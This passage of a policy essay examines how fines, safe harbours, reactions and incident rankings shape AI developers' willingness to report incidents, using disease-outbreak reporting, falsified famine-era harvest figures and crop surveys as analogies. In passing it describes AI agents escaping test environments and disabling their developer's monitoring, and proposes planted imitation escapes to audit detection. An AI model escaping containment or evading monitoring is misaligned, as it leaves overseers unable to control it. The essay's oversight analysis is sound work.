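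But keeping developers liable for harm makes them less willing to report it. Suppose that A's agent did $10 million of damage to another company, and A must pay for it if anyone learns who was responsible. Even with a safe harbour for the report, reporting costs A $8 million + $10 million = $18 million. Silence has an expected cost of 0.1 × (60 + 10 + F) million dollars, so the fine F must be at least $110 million, instead of $20 million, for silence to cost as much as reporting.

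But an incident with a victim is also more likely to be discovered. If the victim's records raise the chance of discovery to 30%, staying silent costs A an average of $21 million even without a fine, so A reports. Protecting only the report should therefore work best for incidents that outsiders can trace, and worst for damage the victim hasn't noticed, where a report would help the victim most.

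The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has proposed a much stricter rule in its *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026). Developers would have to pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, without victims having to prove a defect. This could encourage candour in one respect, because an account of what a developer's engineers knew does less damage in court if the court does not need to decide whether the developer was careless. However, a report that identifies the developer's model as the cause would still be very expensive.

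A near miss leaves no victim to compensate, so the government can give reports of near misses strong protection with little effect on anyone's right to sue. Serious incidents need a duty to report as well as protection. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports are not enough and calls for mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents. Trout and colleagues would require disclosure of severe incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymized database.

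A safe harbour also needs a deadline. Suppose A can claim protection at any time before its secret becomes public, and half the time it gets warning before a discovery becomes public, such as a call from a journalist. If warned, A can file a late report and lose only $8 million; otherwise it loses $80 million, including the $20 million fine. At a 10% chance of discovery, waiting costs 0.1 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 80) = $4.4 million on average, while reporting straight away costs $8 million, so A would wait. Protection should end a fixed number of days after the developer first notices the incident, or as soon as an outsider asks about it, whichever comes first.

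Even with a deadline, A could do better by never looking for incidents, because the $20 million fine applies only to those it knows about. Never looking costs A $6 million on average, while finding and reporting the escape costs $8 million, so A would look only if early repairs saved it more than $2 million. Otherwise, the law would need to impose the same $20 million fine for failing to monitor, so that not knowing about an incident costs as much as hiding it.

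## How others react to a report: disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations

Fines and safe harbours change how a government treats a developer that reports, but cannot stop its customers leaving. Countries that discover a disease outbreak face a similar problem, because other countries may refuse their goods and travellers. When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and lost work, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007).

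The International Health Regulations are meant to get countries to report outbreaks anyway, partly by limiting such reactions. The regulations cover 196 countries, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers them. Under an earlier version, from 1969, countries frequently failed to report diseases and routinely imposed excessive restrictions on trade and travel, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. Countries agreed on a new version in 2005, and it took effect in 2007.

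### What the Regulations require

By 2003 the old rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so a country had no duty to report a new disease. The 2005 Regulations replaced the list with a test, set out in Annex 2, that a country applies to any unusual health event:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
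- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The country must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. Because of the last question, the reaction that tempts a country to keep quiet also counts towards its duty to report. AI laws could borrow this idea. A developer that privately feared losing customers over an event could then no longer treat it as too trivial to report.

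Article 6 gives a country 24 hours to notify the WHO after assessing an event. As with the EU's deadlines for AI developers, a country that investigates slowly gets more time to report, although another rule requires countries to assess urgent events within 48 hours.

Article 9 lets the WHO use unofficial sources, such as news reports and doctors, so it does not have to wait for a country to report an outbreak. Under Article 10, it asks the country to verify what it has heard, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the country will not cooperate, the WHO may share the information with other countries "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk". *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) explains that under the old rules the WHO could not issue such an alert without the affected country's consent.

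Article 43 governs how other countries may react to a report, and *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) describes its conditions. A country may go further than the WHO recommends, but its measures must be based on science and be no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives. If it turns back or delays people or goods for more than 24 hours, it must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. It must also review the measures within three months.

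Almost none of the International Health Regulations can be enforced. A country that hides an outbreak faces no penalty, as the research organization One Health Trust (2011) points out. The WHO can ask a country to justify a travel ban but cannot make it lift the ban, and disputes go to binding arbitration only if the countries involved have accepted it. The WHO's main power is publicity, which works better against a country hiding an outbreak than against one openly closing its border.

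### Why sanctions discourage searching as well as reporting

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government that has imperfect evidence of an outbreak. If it reports, it may receive medical aid, but it will probably lose trade. Their 2007 working paper also covers the earlier decision of how much to spend on looking for outbreaks.

In the simplest version, a country that finds an outbreak reports it if:

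S ≤ (a − b)Y

*S* is the trade the country loses by reporting an outbreak, and *Y* is its loss if there is an epidemic. The outbreak becomes an epidemic with probability *a* if the country gets no aid and *b* if it does.

The country searches only because finding an outbreak lets it report and get aid. Another laboratory is therefore worth building if:

h × g × [(a − b)Y − S] ≥ the cost of the laboratory

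where h is the chance of an outbreak and g is how much the laboratory raises the chance of detecting one.

Suppose an outbreak has a 50% chance of becoming an epidemic, which would cost $1 billion. Aid cuts that chance to 20%, so it is worth $300 million. The chance of an outbreak is 10% a year. The first laboratory raises the chance of detecting one by 40 percentage points, and each further laboratory adds half as much as the one before. Each laboratory costs $2.5 million a year.

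| Trade lost by reporting | Net gain from reporting | Laboratories worth building | Chance of detecting an outbreak | Would it report one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 3 | 70% | Yes |
| $200 million | $100 million | 1 | 40% | Yes |
| $250 million | $50 million | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| $350 million | −$50 million | 0 | 0% | No |

As sanctions grow, the country stops looking for outbreaks before it stops reporting the ones it finds. With sanctions of $250 million, it would still report any outbreak it found, but it has no laboratories to detect one. An inspector who checked only whether its reports were truthful would miss this.

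The model overstates this effect because it assumes a country cannot contain an outbreak without aid. Real countries also look for disease to protect their own people, just as developers look for flaws that would annoy their customers.

Sanctions imposed before a country has found an outbreak make reporting more attractive. The country suffers them even if it stays silent, so reporting adds less to its losses. Malani and Laxminarayan call these preemptive sanctions. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries that had not yet found bird flu in their animals, and in 2006 French shoppers bought 20% less poultry before anyone had found bird flu in France. In the last row of the table, suppose the country would lose $150 million of trade even if it said nothing. Reporting would then cost it only $200 million more than silence, so it would report and build one laboratory.

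The working paper connects this to unravelling. If the WHO could audit countries and reveal their true risk, all but the riskiest countries might ask for one.

Better tests may not lead to more reporting, which is the model's least intuitive result. An accurate test makes a reported outbreak more believable, so trading partners react more strongly to it. It also makes silence more reassuring, so they worry less about countries that report nothing. Both changes weaken the incentive to report. More accurate rumours are less likely to weaken it, because they bring sanctions on a country whether or not it reports. If AI works the same way, better monitoring inside a developer should be paired with better detection outside it, such as the searches of public web records that exposed agent activity in 2026.

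### How countries responded when the consequences changed

In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied bacterial meningitis, for which the consequences of reporting changed twice. They used the cases that 54 African countries reported to the WHO. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination for pilgrims. The vaccine cost $55, which many of them couldn't afford, and governments may have feared that reporting an outbreak would draw attention to their citizens. After a large outbreak in 1996, an international group led by the WHO began to supply subsidized vaccine to countries that could show their cases had passed a set threshold.

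Compared with the trend before 1988, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by an extra 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule, then rose by an extra 6 points a year once a report could bring vaccine. Reports of measles, which neither policy targeted, showed no significant change. When the researchers used measles as a comparison, the fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and became only marginally significant, while the rise was almost 7 points. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rule discouraged it.

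Most of the countries that stopped reporting were outside the "meningitis belt", 21 countries where the disease is common. Only a country that normally had few cases could claim to have none and be believed.

The vaccine programme also standardized how countries reported cases, which might explain some of the rise. But standardization should have had the most effect in belt countries, and the rise was larger outside the belt. Laxminarayan and colleagues still warn that their study cannot prove causation.

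Ge tested whether the WHO's power to publish without consent had a similar effect, counting the WHO's published outbreak notices about 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. In Ge's model, a country with close ties to the major Western powers reports willingly, because those powers will send help and would hurt themselves by cutting the country off. A more isolated country expects bans and little help, so it reports only if the WHO would otherwise publish the news.

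The data fit this prediction. After the reform, notices increased more for countries that voted less like the US at the United Nations. The extra increase was roughly 8% to 38% for each point of distance on Ge's voting scale, depending on the statistical controls, so the direction is more certain than the size. Some of the new notices could have appeared because the WHO became bolder, not because governments became more open, but the result held when Ge removed notices that showed no sign of government cooperation.

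A large AI developer may resemble a well-connected country. Customers that have built their business on its models cannot leave quickly, so it can withstand the reaction to a report. A start-up whose product is easy to replace will probably face a harsher reaction to the same incident.

Limits on other countries' reactions have worked much less well than the WHO's power to publish. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) found that close to 25% of countries imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. During COVID-19, every country covered by the Regulations had done so by the end of March 2020.

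Worsnop and colleagues recorded when each country first imposed a border restriction in those three months. The largest numbers did so in the days after January 30, when the WHO declared an international emergency, and March 11, when it called the outbreak a pandemic. The pattern remained after they allowed for the spread of the virus and media coverage. Several governments, including Japan and the US, cited one of the announcements as a reason for their restrictions, although in January the WHO had advised against restricting travel. Governments faced political pressure to act and no serious penalty for ignoring the advice.

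Some of these restrictions may have been sensible. Ge cites evidence that border closures can help contain an outbreak in its early stages, and Malani and Laxminarayan also assume in their model that sanctions save lives abroad. A rule against all reactions would therefore go too far. Only reactions that do the reporting country a lot of harm and barely protect others are worth preventing.

### SARS, COVID-19 and Omicron

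In November 2002, officials in the Chinese province of Guangdong told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. On November 27, a Canadian-backed system that scans news reports alerted the WHO to a possible flu outbreak in southern China. The WHO asked the Chinese government for details, but the government dismissed the request. After news reports in Hong Kong, the WHO asked again on February 10, and the government confirmed the outbreak but insisted that it was under control.

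Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the disease abroad. The WHO issued its first global alert on March 12, 105 days after the November signal. By May, SARS had infected about 7,000 people in 30 countries. China's economy also suffered despite the country's silence. Hotels lost 80% of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, which also cites an estimate that SARS cost the world economy $40 billion.

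The WHO acted much faster at the start of COVID-19, but it still did not learn of the outbreak from a formal notification. On December 31, 2019, its staff found a public notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked China for information on January 1, received details of 44 cases on January 3 and published its first outbreak notice on January 5.

According to that notice, there was no evidence of significant spread between people. Chinese officials did not confirm such spread until January 20. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before a team in Shanghai published its genome on January 11. Notice within days is much better than notice after three months, but a deadline for the first notice does not ensure that it includes the most useful facts.

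Reports can also get stuck before they reach a national government. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* surveyed field epidemiologists. About 61% thought that keeping officials informed about the outbreaks they had reported did a lot to encourage reporting, compared with 45% for payments or rewards. Some noted that a strong reporting norm can encourage staff to go around a superior who blocks a report. AI companies have similar chains of command, and their engineers may stop reporting problems if they never hear what happened to their earlier warnings.

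South Africa followed the Regulations and suffered for it. On November 24, 2021, it told the WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron, about two weeks after the earliest known sample. Within about a day, Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The US and the European Union soon followed, although the WHO advised against blanket travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this was like punishing the country for its "advanced genomic sequencing".

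Dutch laboratories then found the variant in samples that predated South Africa's report, so it was already in Europe. The bans nevertheless targeted the region whose laboratories had noticed it. This is the case in the model where sanctions make searching less worthwhile. A developer that searches its records thoroughly could suffer similarly if outsiders judge it only by its incident count.

South African scientists kept looking for new variants anyway, and identified two more Omicron variants, BA.4 and BA.5, in 2022. The model leaves out people who publish because they see it as part of their job. Such people may be enough to keep existing laboratories reporting, but finance ministers decide whether to pay for new ones.

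### The 2024 amendments and the pandemic agreement

The amendments to the Regulations that WHO members adopted in June 2024 took effect on September 19, 2025. They let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", the new highest level of alert. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists the conditions for declaring one. In the Council of the EU's copy of the amended text, Article 6 keeps both the Annex 2 test and the 24-hour deadline. The amendments also create a committee to help countries carry out the Regulations, but it can only advise them, and hiding an outbreak still carries no penalty.

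The amendments automatically bind every WHO member that did not reject them or enter a reservation by July 19, 2025, according to South Centre (2025), a research organization of developing countries. New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports that the US sent its rejection on July 18. Italy and a few other countries also rejected them. According to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*, the US government argued that the amendments threatened its right to set its own health policy. The US had already given notice that it would leave the WHO in January 2026.

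The WHO's pandemic agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, is harder to bring into force because it binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect only after 60 have done so. Countries could not sign it until they had agreed on an annex about sharing virus samples and the benefits that come from them. Negotiators were due to present the annex in May 2026.

The annex would reward countries for sharing samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO, at least half of that for free. Indonesia had demanded a similar exchange in 2008, asking for access to vaccines in return for its bird flu samples. But the WHO would distribute these supplies according to need, so a country that shared nothing could still receive some. The reward for any one country's report would therefore be much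 weaker than in the meningitis programme, where a country had to show its cases to get vaccine.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson from the meningitis study is that recipients of a report should offer help. Developer A gets nothing in return for its report, and reporting costs it $14 million more than silence, so help worth more than that would make reporting the better choice. The help could be outside investigators, engineers to repair its test environment, or free computing time, and rivals that gain from the warning could pay for it.

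The WHO's ways of detecting outbreaks would work less well for AI incidents. An outbreak fills hospitals and crosses borders, so journalists, doctors and neighbouring countries can notice it without the government's help. Outsiders can also notice break-ins at other companies without the developer's help, but the WHO's methods would not find an agent that had disabled its developer's monitoring. A developer could deny that kind of incident and expect to be believed, just as countries outside the meningitis belt could when they claimed to have no cases.

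Reactions may also be harsher in AI. A country that bans a neighbour's goods loses trade too, which gives it some reason to hold back. Developer A's rivals gain the customers that A loses, so they have a reason to make its incident sound worse. Article 43 applies only to governments, and no comparable rule could force customers to stay with A, just as none could force tourists to stay in Chinese hotels during SARS.

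No international body has a mandate for AI like the WHO's for disease outbreaks. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them, which the WHO cannot do to countries, but its powers apply only under EU law. The closest to a global forum is the network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. At its first meeting, in November 2024, its members agreed to share research and test results "as appropriate". No institute is obliged to pass on reports of incidents, and the network has no power to ask a developer for verification.

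Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed rules for what the British and American institutes should give the rest of the network. These two matter most because leading developers are based in their countries. Thurnherr asks whether the information could include company secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build or misuse a powerful model. The answers lead to three levels of sharing:

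- **By default:** definitions of an AI incident, and standards for testing models and managing risks.
- **Case by case:** detailed testing methods, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, and results of tests once a model is on the market.
- **Not by default:** reports of cyber incidents at leading developers, and test results from before a model's release.

Under this proposal, the institutes would agree on what counts as an incident but would not routinely exchange detailed reports of the most sensitive ones. Thurnherr's caution is reasonable, because developers that are not legally required to share information may stop sharing it with their own institute if they see their secrets spread abroad. Thurnherr suggests that the institutes could still exchange less detailed reports, or share sensitive material with trusted allies. For a flaw like the one A found, a short warning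 describing how the agent escaped, without naming A or its model, might be enough.

A regulator could also make the reaction to a report fall on the whole industry rather than only on the developer that reported. South Africa suffered because other governments acted as if the variant existed only where it had been found. After A reports a flaw, a regulator could require every developer to check for it and publish the result, so that customers would not leave A for a rival with the same flaw.

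In the running example, lost business makes reporting cost A $2 million more than silence, even with a full safe harbour. If the industry-wide check saved A $3 million of that business, A would report even without a fine. Rivals might resent the cost of the checks and press A to keep quiet next time, so the regulator would need to keep that cost low compared with the damage the checks prevent.

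## When reports decide rewards and levies: false crop statistics

An official reporting a harvest can pick any number, while a country with an outbreak chooses only whether to report it. Governments have used harvest figures to decide whom to promote and how much grain to take, which gave officials reasons to overstate or understate them. A government that judged AI developers by the number of incidents they report would give them similar reasons to misreport.

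### Why officials lie upwards or downwards

Suppose a county official knows that the true harvest is y and reports r. Each unit in the report brings the official a career gain of b and a levy that costs the official t. Misreporting costs (k/2)(r − y)², where k is higher if lies are easier to catch or bring heavier punishment. Squaring the gap makes small exaggerations almost free and large ones expensive. The official's payoff is:

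(b − t)r − (k/2)(r − y)²

Adding one more unit to the report gains the official b − t and raises the cost of lying by k(r − y). The official's best report is the one where these are equal:

r = y + (b − t)/k

So the official exaggerates if b is larger than t, understates if t is larger, and tells the truth if they are equal.

Suppose k is 0.2 in two counties. North harvests 100,000 tonnes, and its official, who hopes for promotion, has a b of 6 and a t of 2 per thousand tonnes. South harvests 110,000 tonnes, and its official, who cares more about the levy, has a b of 2 and a t of 6. North reports 120,000 tonnes and South reports 90,000, so the government wrongly concludes that North had the better harvest. The government could subtract the distortion if it knew b, t and k for each official, but these depend on the official's ambitions and fears, which it can only guess at.

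The levy affects the report only to the extent that it harms the official. If villagers go hungry and the official does not, t may be close to zero, and the official will exaggerate even when the levy ruins everyone else.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China quickly and merge its farms into large communes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao promoted enthusiasts and attacked cautious colleagues. The leader of Henan province lost his post for his caution. These rewards and punishments raised b in the formula, because reporting a high figure now protected an official as well as impressing Mao.

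Officials competed to announce record yields. On June 8 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare, and by late September a claim from Qinghai was four times as high. The highest claim for rice was about 450 tonnes per hectare, more than 40 times a good modern yield.

Little prevented such lies, so k was low. The government had closed private grain markets, so no rise in prices could reveal a shortage. It also controlled the press, and local officials staged tours for visiting leaders. The national statistics bureau had no field offices and relied on local bureaus, which local leaders controlled. Its former director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case the central government asked for them.

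Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later corrections. These are five of them:

| Province | Reported harvest (million tonnes) | Corrected harvest (million tonnes) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

Shandong reported the largest harvest of the 22 provinces, although its true harvest was half of Hunan's. If every province had doubled its figure, the government could still have seen which ones had grain to spare.

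China announced a national harvest of 375 million tonnes, about twice the 1957 figure. Time magazine noted that city dwellers had just learned their grain rations were being cut. The government later lowered its figure to 250 million tonnes, and a later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million. Much earlier, an outside study, *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962), had come close with an estimate of 210 million tonnes.

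China's leaders knew that officials were exaggerating and tried to allow for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, discounted the local reports and gave Mao a harvest estimate of 425 million tonnes, with a guarantee of at least 375 million. So a recipient that knows reports are false can still be badly wrong if it has nothing to compare them with.

The exaggerations affected how much grain the state took. In the mid-1950s it usually took nearly 30% of the harvest. If a county that grew 100 tonnes reported 200, a 30% levy on the reported harvest would take 60 tonnes and leave 40. Actual levies did not rise that far, but in 1959 the state increased its procurement by at least 10% even though the harvest fell by 15%. It also exported a record 4.2 million tonnes of grain that year, net of imports. Farmers sowed grain on about a tenth less land because Mao,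 worried about a surplus, had proposed resting the soil.

Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–61. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticizing the false reports. Mao purged him, and local officials went on reporting high yields.

### How much the false reports mattered

Economists disagree about how much of the famine to blame on false reports. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had fewer privileges and more to gain from promotion. It found that excess procurement was about 3% higher under alternates, and that political rank could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

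Those numbers are no longer safe to use. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. In a follow-up, *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line for full membership. The procurement gap at that line was three times the average gap between the two groups. This supports the idea that ambition drove officials to take too much grain, but it comes from one of the same researchers and concerns the grain officials delivered more than the figures they reported.

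Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, put more weight on the levy itself. They estimate that after procurement in 1959, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what people needed to survive, so the famine depended on how unevenly the remaining food was distributed. Unusually, death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person.

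They argue that the government set each region's quota in advance, from old production figures, and could not adjust it after a bad harvest. In their example, two regions each need 100 tonnes. Region A normally grows 250 tonnes and owes 106, while region B grows 170 and owes 29. If both harvests fall by a fifth, A grows 200 tonnes and keeps 94, but B grows 136 and keeps 107. Only the more productive region starves, even if everyone reports honestly.

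To test this, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest the government would have expected in each of 19 provinces and subtracted the actual harvest. Death rates rose with the size of the shortfall. The researchers calculate that inflexible quotas explain 32–43% of famine deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes. The estimate is 43% without controls for how zealously each province pursued the Great Leap Forward, and 32% with them. Those controls are partly based on Kung and Chen's data on political purges.

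Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas were flexible when the government knew the truth. They test this by comparing two decisions about grain. The central government decided how much to move out of each province, while from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to return to their own villages. If only the provincial officials knew about the famine, only they should have responded to it.

The results fit that prediction. For each tonne that a province's harvest fell short of its 1955–57 average, the central government took about 0.28 tonnes less in 1954 and 0.29 tonnes less in 1956, both years with severe floods. It made no clear reduction in 1959 or 1960, but took 0.12 tonnes less in 1961. For each tonne of shortfall, provincial officials returned an extra 0.15 tonnes to their villages in 1959 and 0.11 in 1960, although many of them were still reporting good harvests.

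This preliminary study shows who acted more clearly than it shows who knew. The central government might have known about the famine and cared more about exports and factories. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely, because peasants were the Communist Party's base and Mao reversed his policies once the famine was undeniable. In late 1960 he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. But the central government had received a few reports of shortages in 1959. It told local officials to find their own solutions, and several months later they reported that the problem was under control.

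The two accounts differ most on which harvest figures officials used to set quotas. Meng and colleagues assume that officials used audited harvests at least two years old, which would have limited the damage from the boasts of 1958. Fan and colleagues write that from 1958 the quotas depended on estimates of the coming harvest, which those boasts would have inflated directly. Both could be partly right, since Meng and colleagues accept that exaggeration could have made rigid quotas worse.

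Under a fixed quota, the levy does not depend on the report, so t is zero and nobody gains by hiding grain to avoid the levy. But the government then takes the same amount in a bad year as in a good one. If it adjusts the levy to the reports, it gives officials a reason to falsify them. The government can avoid both problems by measuring the harvest without relying on the people who owe the levy.

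### Hidden grain and uncollected grain

Before the Great Leap Forward, Chinese village leaders often underreported their grain harvests. Meng and colleagues explain that leaders who hid some of the harvest won support among peasants, had grain left for private profit and kept future quotas low. The practice was common enough to appear on a newspaper list of "ten evils" in the late 1950s. Village leaders had reasons both to underreport and to overreport, and the campaign of 1958 changed which reasons were stronger.

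Years of hiding grain also made true reports of bad harvests harder to believe. A leader who wanted more grain could treat such a report as another attempt to hide the crop.

Crop insurance gives farmers a similar reason to report too little. Suppose a policy guarantees three tonnes per hectare and pays $200 for each tonne below that. Once the reported harvest is below the guarantee, the farmer gets another $200 for each additional tonne he hides. In 2006 Joseph Atwood and colleagues found signs that some American farmers with several insured fields had credited grain from one field to another, so that the first field appeared to have failed.

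In the Soviet Union the government wanted a high estimate, because it took a share of the crop. *A Re-evaluation of Soviet Agricultural Production in the 1920s and 1930s* (Wheatcroft, 1981) describes how political pressure on harvest statistics grew in the 1920s. In 1929 the government purged a council of experts that had failed to produce a figure high enough to justify larger procurements. In 1932 Valerian Osinsky, who headed the central statistical agency, began building an independent network of harvest inspectors. During the 1933 harvest Stalin and his premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, curbed the inspectors' powers and put pressure on local estimates, which rose sharply.

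The Soviet method of measurement then kept the estimates high. Tauger's *The 1932 Harvest and the Famine of 1933* describes these estimates, known as the "biological yield". Before the harvest, inspectors cut selected square metres of grain on a sample of collective farms and used the results to set procurement quotas. Farms lost at least a quarter of the standing grain during harvesting and transport, but until 1939 the rules allowed a deduction of no more than 10%. If 100 tonnes stood in the fields, the state counted at least 90, although no more than 75 reached the barns.

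The gap was sometimes wider. *Russia's Harvest*, a newspaper report from 1934, quotes Osinsky's admission that threshed grain was mostly 30%, 40% or 50% below the biological estimate. For winter wheat in four regions, the official yield after the deduction was 1.18 tonnes per hectare, but farms threshed only 0.74. Political decisions about what to measure and how much could be deducted distorted the figures, even though cutting sample plots looks objective and the inspectors may have weighed every stalk correctly.

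### Random crop cuts and satellites

In colonial India, village officials judged the crop by eye, as a fraction of a "normal" harvest. A poor crop could entitle a district to pay less land tax, so officials had a reason to give low estimates. In the 1930s and 1940s the statisticians Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis and P. V. Sukhatme developed large surveys that replaced these judgements with measurements. Surveyors choose villages at random, then fields within them, then a spot in each field. They mark out a small plot, harvest it, and weigh the grain after threshing and drying. A local official cannot steer them to a good or bad field without breaking the rules, and the weight can be checked on a second visit.

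Mahalanobis also sent two independent teams to survey separate random samples of the same area. If their averages differed by more than chance would explain, at least one team had made mistakes or invented its figures. In a 1940s survey of Bengal's jute crop, his estimate came within 1% of the quantity later traded. The government's field-by-field count fell about 17% short and cost roughly ten times as much.

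Sukhatme showed that small plots, even randomly sited ones, overstate yields because surveyors tend to include plants on the boundary. If a surveyor cuts 5 centimetres too far around a circle with a radius of 61 centimetres (two feet), the estimate rises by 17%. The same mistake on each side of a square five metres across adds only 4%.

The two statisticians also disagreed about who should do the cutting. Mahalanobis preferred specially trained staff, while Sukhatme relied more on officials already working in the districts, who were cheaper but often belonged to the department that collected the land tax. Random sampling keeps officials from choosing which fields are measured, but an official with a stake in the result can still misreport the weight. China also separated measurement from local administration in 1984, when its national statistics bureau set up rural survey teams that answered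 to the bureau instead of to local leaders.

India's crop insurance has made crop cuts worth manipulating again. Under the national scheme, every insured farmer in a village is paid if the village's average yield is low enough, and as few as four cuts can decide the average for a major crop. If yields vary by 40% from plot to plot, the average of four plots has a standard error of 20%, compared with 2% for 400 plots. Four plots are also much easier to tamper with than 400. Insurers and state governments have repeatedly disputed the results, and surveyors now have to upload location-tagged photographs.

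Local officials cannot alter satellite images, so the images can be used to check crop reports. In 1972 the Soviet Union bought about a quarter of the US wheat crop before Americans understood how badly the Soviet harvest had failed. The US government then began estimating foreign harvests from satellite images and weather data. In 1977 its estimate of the Soviet wheat crop, made before the harvest ended, was within about 6% of the figure the Soviet government published the following January.

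The method now works for much smaller fields. In 2020 David Lobell and colleagues compared several ways of measuring maize yields on hundreds of small plots in eastern Uganda, using complete harvests as the standard. Satellite estimates tracked the complete harvests at least as well as farmers' reports or small crop cuts did.

Satellites observe growing plants rather than stored grain, so they cannot detect hidden stores or losses after the harvest. Researchers also need ground measurements to learn what yield a given image implies. If officials have falsified those measurements, the satellite estimates will be wrong too. Since 2023, India's crop insurance scheme has given estimates based on satellites and crop models a weight of at least 30% for rice and wheat. This reduces the gain from tampering with a crop cut, but the cuts still carry most of the weight.

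### Ranking developers by incident counts

A government buyer or an insurer might want to favour AI developers that report fewer incidents. In the formula, each reported incident would then carry a levy, such as a lost contract or a higher premium, with no career gain to offset it. Developers would report too few, and by different amounts. (For capability reports, b may be larger than t, because a strong result can attract investors.)

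Even honest counts can rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose Developer A has 20 incidents a year and detects 80% of them, while Developer B has 60 and detects 20%. If both report everything they find, A reports 16 incidents and B reports 12.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 16 | 12 |

A buyer who preferred the lower count would choose B, even though B has three times as many incidents. A could get below B's count by making its systems safer, but it would have to prevent at least six incidents. It could also let its detection rate fall from 80% to 55%, which would leave it reporting 11 and save money on monitoring. The ranking would punish A for good monitoring, much as the flight bans punished South Africa.

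Paying developers for each report would not solve the problem, because reporting costs some developers more than others. A payment that exactly offset a developer's cost would make b equal to t. But a payment large enough for a start-up that might lose its only big customer could lead an established company to pad its reports with trivial events.

Random sampling could help with common events, such as near misses in which a system's attempt to leave a test environment is blocked. An outside body could draw transcripts at random from every developer and search them all in the same way, so that differences in the results would reflect the systems more than how each developer monitors them. Sampling would work badly for rare events. If each of Anthropic's four serious incidents was in just one of the 481 million transcripts it searched, a random sample of one million would have had less than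 a 1% chance of including any of them.

For rarer events, an outside body could measure what share of them a developer misses. It could secretly plant 50 harmless imitation escapes in each developer's systems and count how many each developer reported. If A reported 40 and B reported 10, the body would divide the 16 real incidents A reported by 0.8 and the 12 B reported by 0.2 to get the true numbers, 20 and 60.

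The correction would also account for some concealment. If B could not tell the imitations from real incidents and hid half of everything it found, it would report 6 real incidents and 5 imitations. Dividing 6 by 0.1, the share of imitations reported, still gives 60. The method fails if developers can recognize the imitations, or if real incidents are harder to detect than imitations. It also needs someone the developer does not control to plant the imitations, the same independence that matters for pollution monitors and paid auditors.

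Like statisticians who are kept separate from tax collectors, the body that collects AI incident reports should not set developers' fees or award them contracts according to how many reports they file. If developers have to pay for investigations and industry-wide checks, a charge based on revenue would cost A the same whether it reported one incident or twenty. The regulator could still respond to each report by sending help or ordering a repair, which would avoid the main weakness of China's fixed quotas.

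## Confidential reporting and databases shared by competitors

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. A controller told the crew they were "cleared for the approach", and the captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. The controller expected the crew to follow their chart, which showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch. The plane hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

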